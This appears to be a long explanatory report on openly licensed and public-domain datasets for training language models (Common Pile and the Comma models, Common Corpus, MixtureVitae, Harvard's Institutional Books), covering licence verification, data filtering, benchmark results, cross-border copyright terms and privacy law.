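The team did much of the licence checking by hand, because a Creative Commons badge on a web page may apply only to one photograph, and software that looks for the badge will let in protected text. The team searched 52 snapshots of Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, for pages with an open licence, then inspected the 1,000 sites with the most text and kept 537. It dropped several popular sources for fear of licence laundering, in which someone reposts copyrighted work under an open licence without the right to do so. It also avoided text written by language models, because it is unsettled whether a developer can openly license the output of a model trained on copyrighted works.

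Public-domain works were even harder to confirm. EleutherAI's dataset announcement, *The Common Pile v0.1*, notes that the public domain is a legal status, not a licence that someone can look up, and that definitive proof of it often doesn't exist.

Public-domain text makes up only about 10% of Comma's training tokens, though it accounts for about 19% of the collected text and half of the filtered text. It consists of patents, court decisions, US government documents, old books and a few smaller sources. Nearly all the rest of the training data is openly licensed, so Comma's results are weak evidence about what a developer could do with the public domain alone.

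Patents account for about 40% of the public-domain tokens, but their copyright status is not entirely simple. Kandpal and colleagues treat them as government works, but inventors and their lawyers write them, and US patent rules allow applicants to put a copyright notice on parts of the text.

### Filtering and weighting the text

The team discarded about three quarters of the data it had collected, and most of what it discarded was code. It kept only files in 15 programming languages that an automatic classifier rated as educational and well documented. Data from small volunteer wikis shrank from 438 gigabytes to 14. Other filters removed text in languages other than English, abusive language, and personal details such as email addresses.

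The software that reads scanned pages of old books makes mistakes such as "tbe" for "the", so the team scored each document by how common its words are in ordinary English and removed the lowest-scoring ones. This and other filters removed nearly two thirds of the text from the Biodiversity Heritage Library, a large collection of scanned natural history. EleutherAI expects that more recent scanning software would dramatically improve the text of almost 300,000 public-domain books in the collection. Old books may therefore seem weaker as training data partly because of scanning errors.

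Next the team removed duplicates, which also reduces memorisation. It treated two documents as duplicates if they shared more than 90% of their 20-word sequences.

The team then deliberately reintroduced some repetition. It trained a separate 1.7-billion-parameter model on each large source, tested it, and gave more weight to the sources whose models scored well. A source's size was a poor guide to its value. Comma's main run went through the largest collection of research papers six times but used only a quarter of the patents. The team assumed that its smallest sources were good and repeated those six times too. At these rates, the trillion-token run works out to only about 315 billion distinct tokens.

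The weighting explains why the public-domain share fell so far. Patents, documents from the US Government Publishing Office and two of the four book collections all got the lowest weight. For the last 38 billion tokens of training, the team switched to its best material, such as textbooks, Wikipedia and programming forums, and used no patents, court decisions or old books. The team judged public-domain text poorly, but it relied on tests made up of short questions about science and common sense. Training on Victorian novels would do little to raise those scores, even if it taught a model to write well.

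### Comparing datasets with identical models

Kandpal and colleagues compared the Common Pile with six other datasets by training identical models with 1.7 billion parameters. Each model was trained on 28 billion tokens from one dataset, so differences in the scores should come mostly from the data. Three of the other datasets, KL3M, Common Corpus and the Open License Corpus, were also intended to use open data. The Pile, OSCAR (lightly filtered web pages) and FineWeb (carefully filtered web pages) contain a lot of copyrighted text.

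All seven tests are multiple choice. ARC contains school science questions, and MMLU contains exam questions in dozens of subjects. Each HellaSwag question describes the start of an everyday scene, such as someone washing a dog, and the model has to choose what happens next. PIQA covers practical tasks, and CommonsenseQA covers ordinary facts. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on each of these five tests, and an average that also includes two smaller tests, OpenBookQA and SocialIQA.

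| Dataset | ARC | MMLU | HellaSwag | PIQA | CommonsenseQA | Average of seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL3M | 31.8 | 26.3 | 29.9 | 58.2 | 26.8 | 34.2 |
| Open License Corpus | 33.1 | 27.5 | 33.8 | 59.4 | 27.7 | 35.3 |
| Common Corpus | 34.2 | 27.0 | 33.6 | 61.0 | 26.4 | 35.7 |
| Common Pile (filtered and weighted) | 38.0 | 29.5 | 39.9 | 65.8 | 29.6 | 39.2 |
| The Pile | 37.0 | 27.8 | 35.8 | 66.8 | 31.5 | 38.0 |
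| OSCAR | 35.4 | 27.6 | 40.8 | 69.7 | 32.1 | 39.4 |
| FineWeb | 38.0 | 29.1 | 48.2 | 73.4 | 33.6 | 42.4 |

Kandpal and colleagues report averages one to two points higher than these, apparently because they include an eighth test, but the order is the same.

The model trained on the Common Pile scored higher than those trained on the other open datasets on every test, and slightly higher on average than the one trained on the Pile. It matched the FineWeb model on ARC but scored much lower on HellaSwag and PIQA. Its 0.4-point lead over the FineWeb model on MMLU means little, because random guessing would score 25 and neither model did much better.

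Two features of the test favoured the Common Pile over the other open datasets. Its makers chose its weights using the same set of tests but used the rival datasets as they were. Common Corpus contains a lot of text in other languages, which helps little with English questions. The makers also checked whether the ready-made questions and answers in the Common Pile gave it an advantage, but removing them lowered the model's average score by less than a point.

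A second team, Nezhurina, Raj and colleagues (2025), repeated the comparison with more training in *open-sci-ref-0.02*. They trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on 300 billion tokens each and used only the English part of Common Corpus. The Common Pile model still beat the Common Corpus model, but by less, averaging 50% across 11 tests against 47%. A model trained on FineWeb-Edu, a version of FineWeb that keeps the most educational pages, averaged 57%. It also scored 48% on the harder ARC science questions, compared with 36% for the Common Pile model, so the Common Pile's good result in science did not hold against web data selected for educational value.

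### The Comma models

Kandpal and colleagues then trained two larger models with seven billion parameters each, Comma 1T on one trillion tokens and Comma 2T on two trillion. They compared these mainly with models of the same size and training length whose developers had used unlicensed text. The table shows some of the scores. HumanEval is a programming test in which the model gets ten attempts at each problem, and the ARC column shows scores on the harder questions only.

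| Model | Training tokens (trillions) | MMLU | ARC | HellaSwag | PIQA | HumanEval | Average of 11 tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1 7B | 1 | 34.8 | 44.5 | 76.2 | 77.2 | 19.9 | 53.4 |
| StableLM 7B | 1 | 45.2 | 50.8 | 75.6 | 77.0 | 23.1 | 54.0 |
| MPT 7B | 1 | 30.2 | 46.5 | 77.6 | 77.3 | 27.3 | 54.3 |
| Comma 1T | 1 | 42.4 | 52.8 | 62.6 | 70.8 | 36.5 | 54.7 |
| Llama 2 7B | 2 | 45.8 | 48.5 | 76.2 | 76.7 | 26.1 | 55.8 |
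| Comma 2T | 2 | 49.8 | 45.8 | 64.4 | 72.5 | 44.2 | 57.4 |
| DeepSeek LLM 7B | 2 | 48.5 | 49.5 | 74.1 | 77.8 | 43.1 | 58.8 |
| Qwen3 8B | 36 | 77.0 | 57.2 | 77.0 | 78.2 | 94.5 | 71.3 |

Both Comma models average slightly higher than the matching Llama model, but only because of the two coding tests. Without those tests, Comma 1T averages 58.9 to Llama 1's 59.9, and Comma 2T averages 60.6 to Llama 2's 62.1. The gaps are small, so it is fair to call the Comma and Llama models level with or without the coding tests. Comma's strength in code is unsurprising, since programmers have shared an enormous amount of code under open licences and the team picked the best of it.

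Individual benchmark scores are less reliable than the averages. Comma 2T scored seven points lower than Comma 1T on the harder ARC questions, despite training on the same mixture for twice as long. Comma 2T was also a rough experiment, because the team trained on the same data again, repeating some sources up to 16 times. Kandpal and colleagues think a mixture designed for two trillion tokens would do better.

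The best evidence about training on public-domain text comes from an extra run of the one-trillion-token model. In the first third of the run, about 96% of the text was in the public domain, most of it patents. The middle third used the normal mixture, and the last third used the sources that seemed most useful for the tests. Over the whole run, more than a third of the tokens were in the public domain, compared with a tenth for Comma 1T. The model averaged 53.5 on the tests, and a similar run with the normal mixture throughout averaged 53.8.

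This suggests that a developer can replace much openly licensed text with patents and old books and lose little performance, as long as better text follows. But the specially chosen text in the last third of training may have made up for a weak start. The team did not train a seven-billion-parameter model on public-domain text from start to finish.

### Why Comma is weak on everyday reasoning

Comma 1T trails Llama 1 by nearly 14 points on HellaSwag and 6 on PIQA. Kandpal and colleagues suspect this is because the Common Pile lacks text on the relevant subjects. They cite earlier research finding that HellaSwag scores depend most on personal blogs, tutorials, and pages about hobbies and sports. Few people put an open licence on this kind of writing. Foodista, a recipe site, supplies about one in 8,000 of Comma's training tokens, and video transcripts, which include tutorials and vlogs, supply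 less than half a percent.

EleutherAI's announcement offers another explanation for the gap with FineWeb. FineWeb's makers started with far more text, so they could keep only the best. If this is the main reason, the gap should narrow as people release more open text, whatever it is about.

Both explanations are probably partly true. OSCAR's web pages were only lightly filtered, yet the OSCAR model beat the Common Pile model on HellaSwag, PIQA and CommonsenseQA. Strict filtering cannot explain that, so the subjects the text covers must matter. But missing hobby pages can't easily explain FineWeb-Edu's large lead in school science, where the freedom to select from a huge pool is the likelier cause.

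The missing blogs include some of the most useful everyday writing. A developer that trains only on open data gives them up to avoid claims that would mostly be small, because bloggers rarely register their copyright.

### How Comma compares with newer models

Llama 1 and Llama 2 came out in 2023, and by the time the Common Pile appeared, developers were training small models on far more text. Qwen3 8B, which Alibaba released in April 2025, is slightly larger than Comma but was trained on 36 trillion tokens. It scored 77.0 on MMLU, compared with 49.8 for Comma 2T, and 94.5 on HumanEval, compared with 44.2.

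Kandpal and colleagues say that nobody can fairly compare models with such different training budgets, and they include Qwen3 only as a reference point. That is right for judging the quality of each token, but less helpful to a company deciding what to train on. A company that uses the whole web can keep adding new text, while Comma 2T had already run short and was training on repeated data. Matching an older model on an equal budget does not show that open data could have supported Qwen3's budget, let alone those of the leading models of 2026.

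Open Future's *Common Pile and Institutional Books datasets chart two pathways for AI Commons* presents the new datasets as an answer to doubts about whether open data is robust enough without huge web scrapes. The Comma models answer those doubts for small models of the 2023 generation. They lack post-training, and EleutherAI has said it wants openly licensed data for that stage too.

### MixtureVitae and other successors

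EleutherAI called its dataset version 0.1 to signal that larger versions would follow, but no second version appears to have come out by December 2026. The closest thing to a successor is another group's dataset, described in *MixtureVitae* (Nguyen, May and colleagues, 2025). Its 211 billion tokens combine open text with a large amount of AI-written material, including worked mathematics problems and examples of instructions.

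In tests of 1.7-billion-parameter models, those trained on MixtureVitae solved 53% of school mathematics problems, compared with 6% for those trained on the Common Pile. On a programming test, the scores were 38% and 22%, while models trained on most of the web datasets solved almost none of the problems. When Nguyen and colleagues removed the instructions and mathematics from MixtureVitae in a shorter training run, the mathematics score fell from 47% to 3%. MixtureVitae included the practice questions published alongside the mathematics test, which will have helped, but the result held when the team excluded test questions that overlapped with the training data.

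MixtureVitae nearly caught up with FineWeb-Edu in the second team's comparison, with an average of 56% against 57%. Nezhurina and colleagues, several of whom also worked on MixtureVitae, attribute almost all of the improvement to MMLU and CommonsenseQA, two tests they think favor models trained on instructions. FineWeb-Edu still led on the other nine tests, 64% to 59%.

MixtureVitae's legal position is also weaker than the Common Pile's. Nguyen and colleagues include some government websites on a fair use argument, and they find part of their web text by searching for licence keywords. Their AI-written material comes from permissively licensed models, but those licences don't cover the works the models were trained on. If a court held that training on those works made the models' output infringing, MixtureVitae would lose the part that makes it competitive. No court has ruled this way, and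 a developer that accepts the risk gets a much more capable small model.

Other groups have used the Common Pile or Comma. In the first stage of training a seven-billion-parameter model, the Danish Foundation Models project took a third of the text from the Common Pile. *Applying the Chinese Wall Reverse Engineering Technique to Large Language Model Code* (2025) reports a code-editing experiment that used Comma 1T because the model's developers had paid attention to licences. *Detecting Non-Membership in LLM Training Data via Rank Correlations* (2026) describes a way to show that a model had not seen a given dataset, and the work included further training a small model on Common Pile documents. A reliable test of this kind would help a developer falsely accused of copying.

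### Using an open-data model to limit copying

A model trained on open data can also be useful without being very capable. He, Hayase and colleagues (2026) use one in *Anchored Decoding* to stop a stronger model from reproducing copyrighted books. They trained TinyComma, a small model with 1.8 billion parameters, on 169.5 billion tokens from the Common Pile. TinyComma divides text into the same tokens as Meta's Llama 3.1, so software can combine the two models' predictions directly.

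A language model writes by giving every possible next token a probability and then picking one. Anchored Decoding asks both models for their probabilities at each step. If they roughly agree, Llama's prediction goes through almost unchanged. If Llama is nearly certain of a word that TinyComma finds unlikely, Llama may be reciting something it has memorised, and the method pulls the result towards TinyComma. The combined probability of each token is proportional to

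(TinyComma's probability)^w × (Llama's probability)^(1 − w)

where w lies between 0 and 1. The software picks the smallest w that keeps the result within a set distance of TinyComma's prediction. It measures this distance with Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average logarithm of the ratio between two sets of probabilities.

The user sets a budget for the whole passage. Suppose Llama would otherwise recite a sentence in which TinyComma gives each correct word a probability of one in 1,000. Reproducing each word with certainty would use ln(1,000), or about 6.9 units. A budget of 0.5 units per token over 200 tokens gives 100 units, enough for about 14 such words. Stretches that TinyComma predicts well use little of the budget, and the software saves the remainder for later. It also cuts the budget at the start if the user's prompt looks like a passage Llama has memorised, because He and colleagues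 found that copying tends to begin early in a response.

They tested the method on extracts from 16 copyrighted novels, looking for settings that removed at least 75% of the difference between how much Llama 3.1 70B copied and how much TinyComma did. At the best of these settings, the combined model scored 4.0 out of 5 for fluency, and web searches supported 53% of the claims it made in short biographies. TinyComma alone scored 3.0 and 9%, and the strongest rival method scored 3.8 and 44%. Running both models took only about 1.1 times as long as running Llama alone.

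The word "provably" in the paper's subtitle refers to a proven limit on the distance from TinyComma, not on infringement. The limit applies to an average over many possible responses, so a single response could still contain a long copied passage. A high enough budget would also let Llama reproduce memorized text without restriction. The method treats anything TinyComma would write as safe, which is true only if the Common Pile contains no copyrighted novels.

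Anchored Decoding also does not address infringement that occurs before a model generates text. Meta had already copied the books by the time it finished training Llama. A filter on Claude's responses would not have reduced what Anthropic paid to settle *Bartz*.

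## Common Corpus: checking licences and copyright terms across countries

The Common Pile's makers collected English text and used US law to judge the copyright status of their old books. Pleias, a French AI company, took on a harder task with Common Corpus, which combines text in dozens of languages from libraries, governments and websites in Europe and the United States. Pleias markets it as the world's largest "rights-cleared" dataset for language models. Most of the text probably deserves that description, but some does not, for reasons that apply to any dataset that claims to be free to use.

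### What Common Corpus contains

Langlais, Chizhov and colleagues (2025), in *Common Corpus*, count 517 million documents and just under two trillion tokens, which they divide into six collections.

| Collection | Tokens (billions) | Share | Main contents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Culture | 886 | 44% | Old books and newspapers, mostly from national libraries |
| Open Government | 407 | 20% | Patent office records, EU law, US court decisions, company reports |
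| Open Code | 283 | 14% | Software from GitHub |
| Open Science | 281 | 14% | Research papers and theses |
| Open Web | 73 | 4% | Wikipedia, Stack Exchange, YouTube transcripts |
| Open Semantic | 68 | 3% | Facts from Wikidata, rewritten as plain text |

Pleias labels 57% of the tokens as public domain, a much larger share than in the Common Pile. Nearly half of the dataset is in English and about 14% is in French. Nine languages, including Latin, have at least 10 billion tokens each. Latin has nearly 80 times as many tokens as Hindi because the dataset depends on what European and American libraries have scanned.

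Pleias trained two small models on this text, with 350 million and 1.2 billion parameters. On a test of grammar in many languages, the larger one chose the correct sentence 79.7% of the time, compared with 79.9% for Google's Gemma 3 1B. It did worse on two tests of everyday reasoning, scoring 53% and 54% against Gemma's 59% on both. Guessing would score 50% on those tests, because each question has two possible answers. Langlais and colleagues describe their models as comparable to others of their size, which is fair for grammar but generous for reasoning. They also accept that Common Corpus is only large enough to train small models.

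### How a free licence can turn out to be false

A laundered licence, posted by someone who does not own the work, is worthless, and everyone who relies on it may be infringing.

Licence laundering is easy on YouTube because anyone who uploads a video can mark it CC BY, the Creative Commons licence that asks only for credit. The dataset description for Common Pile's *Creative Commons YouTube* refers to "rampant license laundering" on the site. The Common Pile team therefore hand-picked about 2,000 channels that consistently release their own material. Pleias used too many channels for anyone to check by hand. It took transcripts of more than two million videos, which came from over 400,000 channels according to Princeton University.

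*Towards Best Practices for Open Datasets for LLM Training* (Baack, Biderman and colleagues, 2025), whose co-authors include Pierre-Carl Langlais of Pleias, describes the process of building Pleias' YouTube-Commons as relatively straightforward. Pleias found videos marked CC BY and collected their transcripts, without excluding any for their contents. It has since expanded the collection towards 4.4 million videos. In *YouTube Commons and EUVoxCommons*, Pleias calls its speech data "copyright-compliant" but describes no check that uploaders own what they post. Even an honest uploader may post material that someone else owns. A teacher who reads a chapter of a modern novel aloud, for example, owns only the recording.

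Wrong metadata is a separate problem, since a catalogue can list an open licence that nobody granted. OpenAlex, a free catalogue of academic work, supplies 192 billion tokens of Common Corpus, almost a tenth of the total. Langlais and colleagues kept the items that OpenAlex lists as public domain, CC BY or CC BY-SA. Kandpal and colleagues refused to use OpenAlex for the Common Pile because it is "known to provide inaccurate licensing information". Errors can come from confusing two versions of a paper, because the author's draft may be openly licensed while the publisher's edited version is not.

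Kandpal and colleagues give no error rate, but even a low one would matter. Pleias' science documents average about 14,600 tokens, so if OpenAlex were wrong about 1% of the text, the error would affect roughly 130,000 papers. Software is unlikely to catch all of these mistakes. The Open Source Initiative's *Building Public Data for LLMs* reports that automated tools for detecting licences are unreliable, partly because websites often show a licence as an icon or put it in a footer that the tools cannot reach.

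A third mistake is to rely on a licence that covers only the collection. The web datasets FineWeb and Dolma both carry ODC-By, an open database licence. It covers any rights the compilers have in the collection and leaves the copyright in each web page with its owner. Baack and colleagues say that many people nevertheless believe Dolma is openly licensed. Kandpal and colleagues left out a collection of comments from Hacker News, a technology forum, because they could not be confident that the licence came from the people who wrote the comments.

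The label "public domain" can be just as unreliable. Langlais and colleagues apply it to their financial documents, which include 9.7 billion tokens of annual reports that American companies wrote and may still own. KL3M includes similar reports, but its makers did not claim that nobody owned them.

Cleaning can also complicate the copyright status of a public-domain text. Pleias corrects scanning errors with a model built on Meta's Llama 3, which may rewrite badly damaged pages rather than correct them. Some of the historical text therefore comes partly from a model trained on copyrighted works. The Common Pile team tried to avoid using such text. The legal risk seems small when the corrected text stays close to the original page.

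### Pleias' licence records

Kandpal and colleagues also criticised Common Corpus for not keeping full licence information for each document. Pleias' *Common Corpus*, which describes the November 2024 release, is consistent with this criticism. It lists no licence field, although it says all of the data allows commercial use. By February 2025, Pleias was presenting document-level provenance as a realistic goal, in a passage that jmason.ie's *PleIAs/common_corpus* (2025) quotes.

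Pleias does not seem to have answered the criticism directly. It lists a licence field for every document in the current version of its paper, but elsewhere in the paper promises licence information only for "the vast majority of the corpus". The records have clearly improved, but about 10 billion tokens have the label "Open license", which does not identify any particular licence or its conditions.

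About 248 billion tokens, or 12% of the dataset, also fall outside the ten most common licence labels. The tenth label covers only 1.9 billion tokens, so it would take more than 130 rarer licences to cover the rest. Software has many obscure licences, but some of this text probably has no recorded licence.

Good records let a developer remove a source that turns out to be unsafe, give credit where a licence requires it, and show that a work was openly licensed on the day it was copied. Owners sometimes change their licences, and although a Creative Commons licence continues to protect people who already received the work under it, they may have to prove that they did.

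### What a good-faith mistake costs

In the US, copyright infringement does not require intent. A developer that trains on a novel released under a false licence has infringed unless fair use applies, even if it believed the licence was valid. The copyright owner can claim damages and ask the court to order the developer to stop using the work.

Good faith can reduce statutory damages. For 1,000 registered books, the ordinary minimum is $750,000, but a court could lower it to $200,000 if the developer had no reason to suspect infringement. The maximum is $30 million, or $150 million if the infringement was wilful. A developer usually cannot claim the reduction if it had access to published copies with a copyright notice, which nearly all modern books carry. Ignoring warnings is also risky, because courts can treat recklessness as wilful. A company that knows about the doubts over OpenAlex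 and uses it without any checks will find it harder to argue that it infringed innocently.

Weinberg (2025), in *do open datasets matter*, asks how many wrongly licensed tokens should disqualify a dataset, and whether ten would be enough if Disney owned them. US courts award statutory damages per work, so the number of tokens has little effect on the amount. Infringing a thousand short stories could cost more than infringing one long encyclopedia.

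Baack and colleagues propose a safe harbour, which would give organisations time to correct licensing errors before facing legal consequences. US law already offers similar protection to websites that host other people's uploads, provided they remove infringing material when the copyright owner complains. This may protect a site that hosts a dataset, but it does not help a developer that has already trained on the data.

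### Whether licence conditions bind a trained model

Even a genuine open licence usually comes with conditions. About 290 billion tokens of Common Corpus are under CC BY, and another 75 billion are under CC BY-SA, the share-alike licence that Wikipedia uses. The MIT licence, which covers 143 billion tokens of code, requires people who pass on the code to include its copyright notice.

These conditions matter only if training is not fair use. In that case, Weinberg points out that it is unclear how a model should credit the people who wrote two trillion tokens. An open licence is therefore a weaker backup than it first appears.

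The Creative Commons conditions are somewhat easier to meet than this suggests. They apply when someone shares the work or an adapted version of it, so a company that keeps its training copies private may never trigger them. CC BY also allows credit in any reasonable form, including a link to a page with the required information. A developer could publish a list of every document and its author, if the dataset recorded them.

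The main dispute is whether releasing a model counts as sharing the works it learned from. Developers can argue that a model is a set of numbers from which most of the texts cannot be recovered. Authors can reply that models reproduce some passages. The Munich court that ruled against OpenAI over song lyrics treated memorised text as a copy inside the model. The case for applying licence conditions is therefore strongest for memorised passages. It is much harder to argue that training on one Wikipedia article obliges a company to release its whole model under Wikipedia's licence.

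No court appears to have decided that question. A judge allowed a claim for breach of open-source licences to proceed in a lawsuit that programmers brought in 2022 over Copilot, GitHub's coding assistant. The stakes are higher than in an ordinary contract dispute because a US appeals court held in *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008) that breaking an open licence's conditions can be copyright infringement.

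Under version 4.0 of the Creative Commons licences, a user who breaks a condition regains permission by fixing the problem within 30 days of discovering it. Version 3.0, which Pleias lists for YouTube-Commons, has no such provision.

### When a book is free in one country but not another

For books from the first half of the twentieth century, the US term usually runs from publication, while the European term runs from the author's death. George Orwell published *Nineteen Eighty-Four* in 1949 and died in January 1950:

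- **United States:** 1949 + 95 = 2044, so the novel enters the public domain on 1 January 2045.
- **European Union:** 1950 + 70 = 2020, so the novel entered the public domain on 1 January 2021.

Pleias' rules would allow this novel into Common Corpus. Where Pleias checked the rights itself, it applied the 95-year term to American authors and life plus 70 years to everyone else. But US courts apply the US term to a foreign author's book even if its copyright has expired in the author's country. An American developer that trusted the label could be copying a book that will remain under US copyright for another 18 years.

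The rule works better in Europe. EU countries generally stop protecting an American book when its US copyright ends, even if the author died less than 70 years ago. William Faulkner died in 1962, but *As I Lay Dying* entered the public domain in France on 1 January 2026, the same day as in the US. Germany is an exception because of an 1892 treaty with the United States, so the novel remains under copyright there until the end of 2032.

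The Common Pile has the opposite weakness, because it selected old books by their US copyright status. Agatha Christie's *The Murder of Roger Ackroyd* (1926) would qualify, since it is in the public domain in the US. But Christie died in 1976, so the book is under copyright in the EU until the end of 2046.

For newspapers and works with no known author, Pleias used a much stricter cut-off of 1884. It subtracted 70 years from 2024 for the copyright term and another 70 for the longest time an author was likely to live after publication. This is very safe, but it excludes nearly half a century of works that are already in the public domain in the US.

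Pleias did not apply the cut-off where it could rely on a library's assurance. Its German newspapers run to 1957, and one European collection includes articles from as late as 1990. In the EU, even an unsigned article normally stays under copyright for 70 years after publication, so one from 1957 is protected until the end of 2027. A library may have permission to display such an issue but be unable to pass that permission on.

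Baack and colleagues suggest that the EU and public libraries should certify which works are free to use, so that each developer does not have to repeat this research. The European registry CommonsDB is an attempt at such a shared record.

### Which country's law applies

Each country's copyright law governs copying within its borders, so the law that applies to training is normally that of the country where the servers make the copies, wherever the company is based. A developer could train on *Nineteen Eighty-Four* without permission in a French data centre, but in Virginia it would need permission or a fair use defence. Downloading a dataset to a computer in the United States also makes a copy under US law, even before training begins.

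A company that sells a model must comply with the law of each country where it offers the model. US copyright law does not generally cover copying that took place entirely abroad, so if the model trained in France went on sale in the US, Orwell's estate would probably have to show that the model contained the novel or reproduced parts of it.

Courts disagree about when a model contains a work. Unlike the Munich court, the High Court in London held in *Getty Images v. Stability AI* (2025) that an image model was not an infringing copy because it did not store the photographs. Getty had already dropped its claim over the training because it lacked evidence that any training had happened in the UK.

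The EU's AI Act complicates this division. Anyone who sells a general-purpose model in the EU must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law. Signing the EU's code of practice is voluntary, so *Copyright in AI Pre-Training Data Filtering* (Kyrychenko, Mudryi and Chaklosh, 2026) goes too far in concluding that foreign companies must follow the code's copyright rules wherever they train. According to the Act's preamble, the duty to have a policy applies wherever training took place, but this probably doesn't make copying in Virginia an infringement of European copyright.

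### Risks that copyright status does not remove

Public-domain text can still contain personal information, and the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, applies to that information even when it is already public. The GDPR does not cover the dead, so most nineteenth-century newspapers pose little risk. But Common Corpus also contains 22.6 billion tokens from CourtListener, a database of US court documents, and a court judgment can include a living person's medical history.

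Pleias replaces phone numbers, email addresses, bank account numbers and similar details with realistic substitutes. Its software initially caught only 55–60% of the texts containing phone numbers, and Pleias raised this to 85% with its own search patterns. It does not remove names. According to Techdirt's *An Open Training Set For AI Goes Global*, the dataset's press release says that Pleias took extensive steps to ensure GDPR compliance. Removing contact details helps, but a developer must also have a legal basis for using personal data and must respect people's right to object. Kyrychenko and colleagues report that the Italian regulator fined OpenAI €15 million in 2024, partly because it had trained ChatGPT without first identifying a legal basis. OpenAI said it would appeal.

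European law also protects databases separately from their contents. For 15 years, a company that invests substantially in collecting or checking information can stop others from extracting a large part of it, even if no item is under copyright. In 2008, the EU's highest court held that a publisher could infringe this right by using a university's list of important German poems to choose the contents of a CD-ROM, even though the poems were old and the publisher took most of the texts from its own sources. The US has no equivalent right, but South Korea does, and Kyrychenko and colleagues report that courts there have applied it to web scraping.

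Defamation law concerns a model's output about people, so clean training data offers little protection. A journalist using ChatGPT once received a false statement that Mark Walters, an American radio host, had been accused of embezzlement. Walters sued, and a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in 2025, partly because the company warned users about errors and the journalist had not believed the claim. Training on court records could create similar problems if a model's output presents an allegation from a lawsuit as proven.

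People can also have rights over the commercial use of their face, name or voice, and someone else's open copyright licence does not waive those rights. In 2007, Virgin Mobile used a photograph of a Texas teenager, Alison Chang, in an Australian advertising campaign. The photographer had posted the picture on Flickr under a CC BY licence, but Chang had never agreed to appear in an advertisement. Her family sued, and the court dismissed the case because it lacked jurisdiction over the Australian company, without deciding whether the advertisement had violated her rights. YouTube-Commons raises the same issue with voices, since a CC BY licence from the person who uploaded an interview does not give a developer permission to imitate the guest's voice.

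## Harvard's Institutional Books: how many free books libraries can supply

Common Corpus gets most of its public-domain text from libraries, which have also scanned many old books that no open dataset contains. In June 2025 the Institutional Data Initiative, a group at Harvard Law School's library, released the text of 983,004 volumes as Institutional Books 1.0. The group's unusually detailed figures on these volumes can be used to estimate how much text other libraries could add.

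### What the collection contains

*Institutional Books 1.0* (Cargnelutti, Brobston and colleagues, 2025) reports 242 billion tokens, or about 246,000 per volume, counted with the tokenizer from OpenAI's GPT-4o. Another developer's tokenizer split the same text into about a quarter more tokens, so token totals from different datasets are only roughly comparable.

English accounts for 44% of the tokens, German for 17% and French for 14%. The rest are in more than 200 other languages. Only 45 languages in the collection have more than 100 million tokens each.

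About 60% of the scanned volumes date from between 1820 and 1920, and the catalogue gives no usable date for another third. The team trained a small model to assign each volume a subject from its catalogue entry. The largest subjects were language and literature (24%), law (13%), philosophy, psychology and religion (12%), and science (11%). Medicine made up 3% and technology less than 2%. These labels can make the collection sound more useful for modern questions than it is, because nearly all the medical books predate antibiotics and nearly all the science books predate the discovery of DNA's structure.

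The books' length is an advantage. Most web pages are short, but more than 629,000 of the Harvard volumes exceed 100,000 tokens, so a model can train on arguments and plots that run for hundreds of pages. The developers of K2-V2, an open reasoning model, used the collection as a source of long documents.

### From the shelf to the dataset

Google scanned the books under a partnership with Harvard that began in 2006, and its OCR software turned the page images into text. Harvard's team had to request the files back through Google's online system, which took at least 15 days. The team could not retrieve about 71,000 of the 1.08 million volumes on Google's list, perhaps because Google never scanned some of them.

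The team checked which volumes were free to use by looking up their barcodes in the rights database of HathiTrust, a digital library that research universities run together and that keeps its own copy of Harvard's scans. The database listed 786,964 volumes as public domain worldwide, 196,171 as public domain only in the United States, and 375 as released under CC0. The dataset includes all three groups, except for a few hundred volumes with almost no text. A developer training in France would need to remove the US-only volumes, about a fifth of the total, or research their authors' dates of death.

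The team then looked for duplicates, since a library often owns several copies or printings of a book. Software reduced each text to a short fingerprint based on overlapping runs of seven characters and grouped the volumes whose fingerprints matched. It rejected a match if the languages differed or if one text was at least 15% longer than the other. The team checked 100 groups by hand and found that 97 were correct. The method found 41,366 surplus copies, about 4% of the collection. The team labelled them, which lets developers filter them out, but left them in because historians may want every printing.

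*Institutional Books — Enriched Text* (Lowry-Duda, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2026) describes a cleaned version that the group published in August 2026. They removed 273 million running titles, 434 million page numbers and nearly 2 million pages that were mostly duplicate scans. They also separated indexes, title pages and similar material from the main text.

Words split across two lines needed more care. The software should join "informa-" and "tion" into one word, but keep the hyphen between "mother-in-" and "law". It compared the possible versions with spelling patterns from the same book and from other books in the same language, then chose the most likely one. It removed the hyphen in about 89% of cases, 2.3 billion times in all.

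The cleaned text has 217 billion tokens, 10% fewer than the original's 242 billion, but only 3% fewer characters. This is probably because a tokenizer splits a broken word into more tokens than a whole one. Some of the original tokens were therefore artifacts of the printed page, and the cleaned count, about 221,000 tokens per volume, better indicates how much text a model could learn from.

Lowry-Duda and colleagues also found that about 5% of the collection's 1.39 billion paragraphs were near-copies of another paragraph, usually one in a different book. The two largest groups were versions of a notice inside the back cover that warned borrowers of a fine of five cents a day, which the software found more than 40,000 times. The team deleted these notices and labelled the other repeats so that each developer can decide whether to keep them.

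Processing a million scanned books is cheap. The team designed its software so that one small desktop AI computer could finish most of the work within a month. The main exception was a test of how predictable each paragraph is, which took about 2,000 hours on Nvidia A100 chips. At a rental price of $2 an hour, that would cost about $4,000.

### How accurate the text is

Cargnelutti and colleagues give two scores out of 100 for the quality of the collection's OCR text. Google's own score averages 88.4. The other, from a Pleias program that checks whether passages look like text in a language it recognises, averages 88.2. Nobody has published a measured OCR error rate for the whole collection. Measuring one would require comparing a sample of the text with the page images, and the team postponed the general release of those images.

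The team inspected random samples and found that most of the text had few errors. A score of 88 does not mean that 88% of the characters are right. At that accuracy, a typical page in the collection, which has about 2,100 characters, would contain around 250 mistakes and be barely readable. The team could not fully explain why the two scores differ by about 10 points for books from the eighteenth and twentieth centuries.

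Tables are a known weakness because the OCR software often put each cell on its own line, which kept the numbers but lost their rows and columns. In an old book of multiplication tables, the cleaning software treated some of the answers as page numbers and deleted an average of nearly nine numbers a page. The cleaning software also left out a Dutch legal reference work because the whole book was one large table. A developer therefore gets much less from statistical yearbooks and engineering tables than from novels, even where OCR read every digit correctly.

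The predictability test gives another rough indication of quality. A small language model read each paragraph, and the team calculated

bits per byte = −log₂(probability the model gave to the paragraph) ÷ length in bytes

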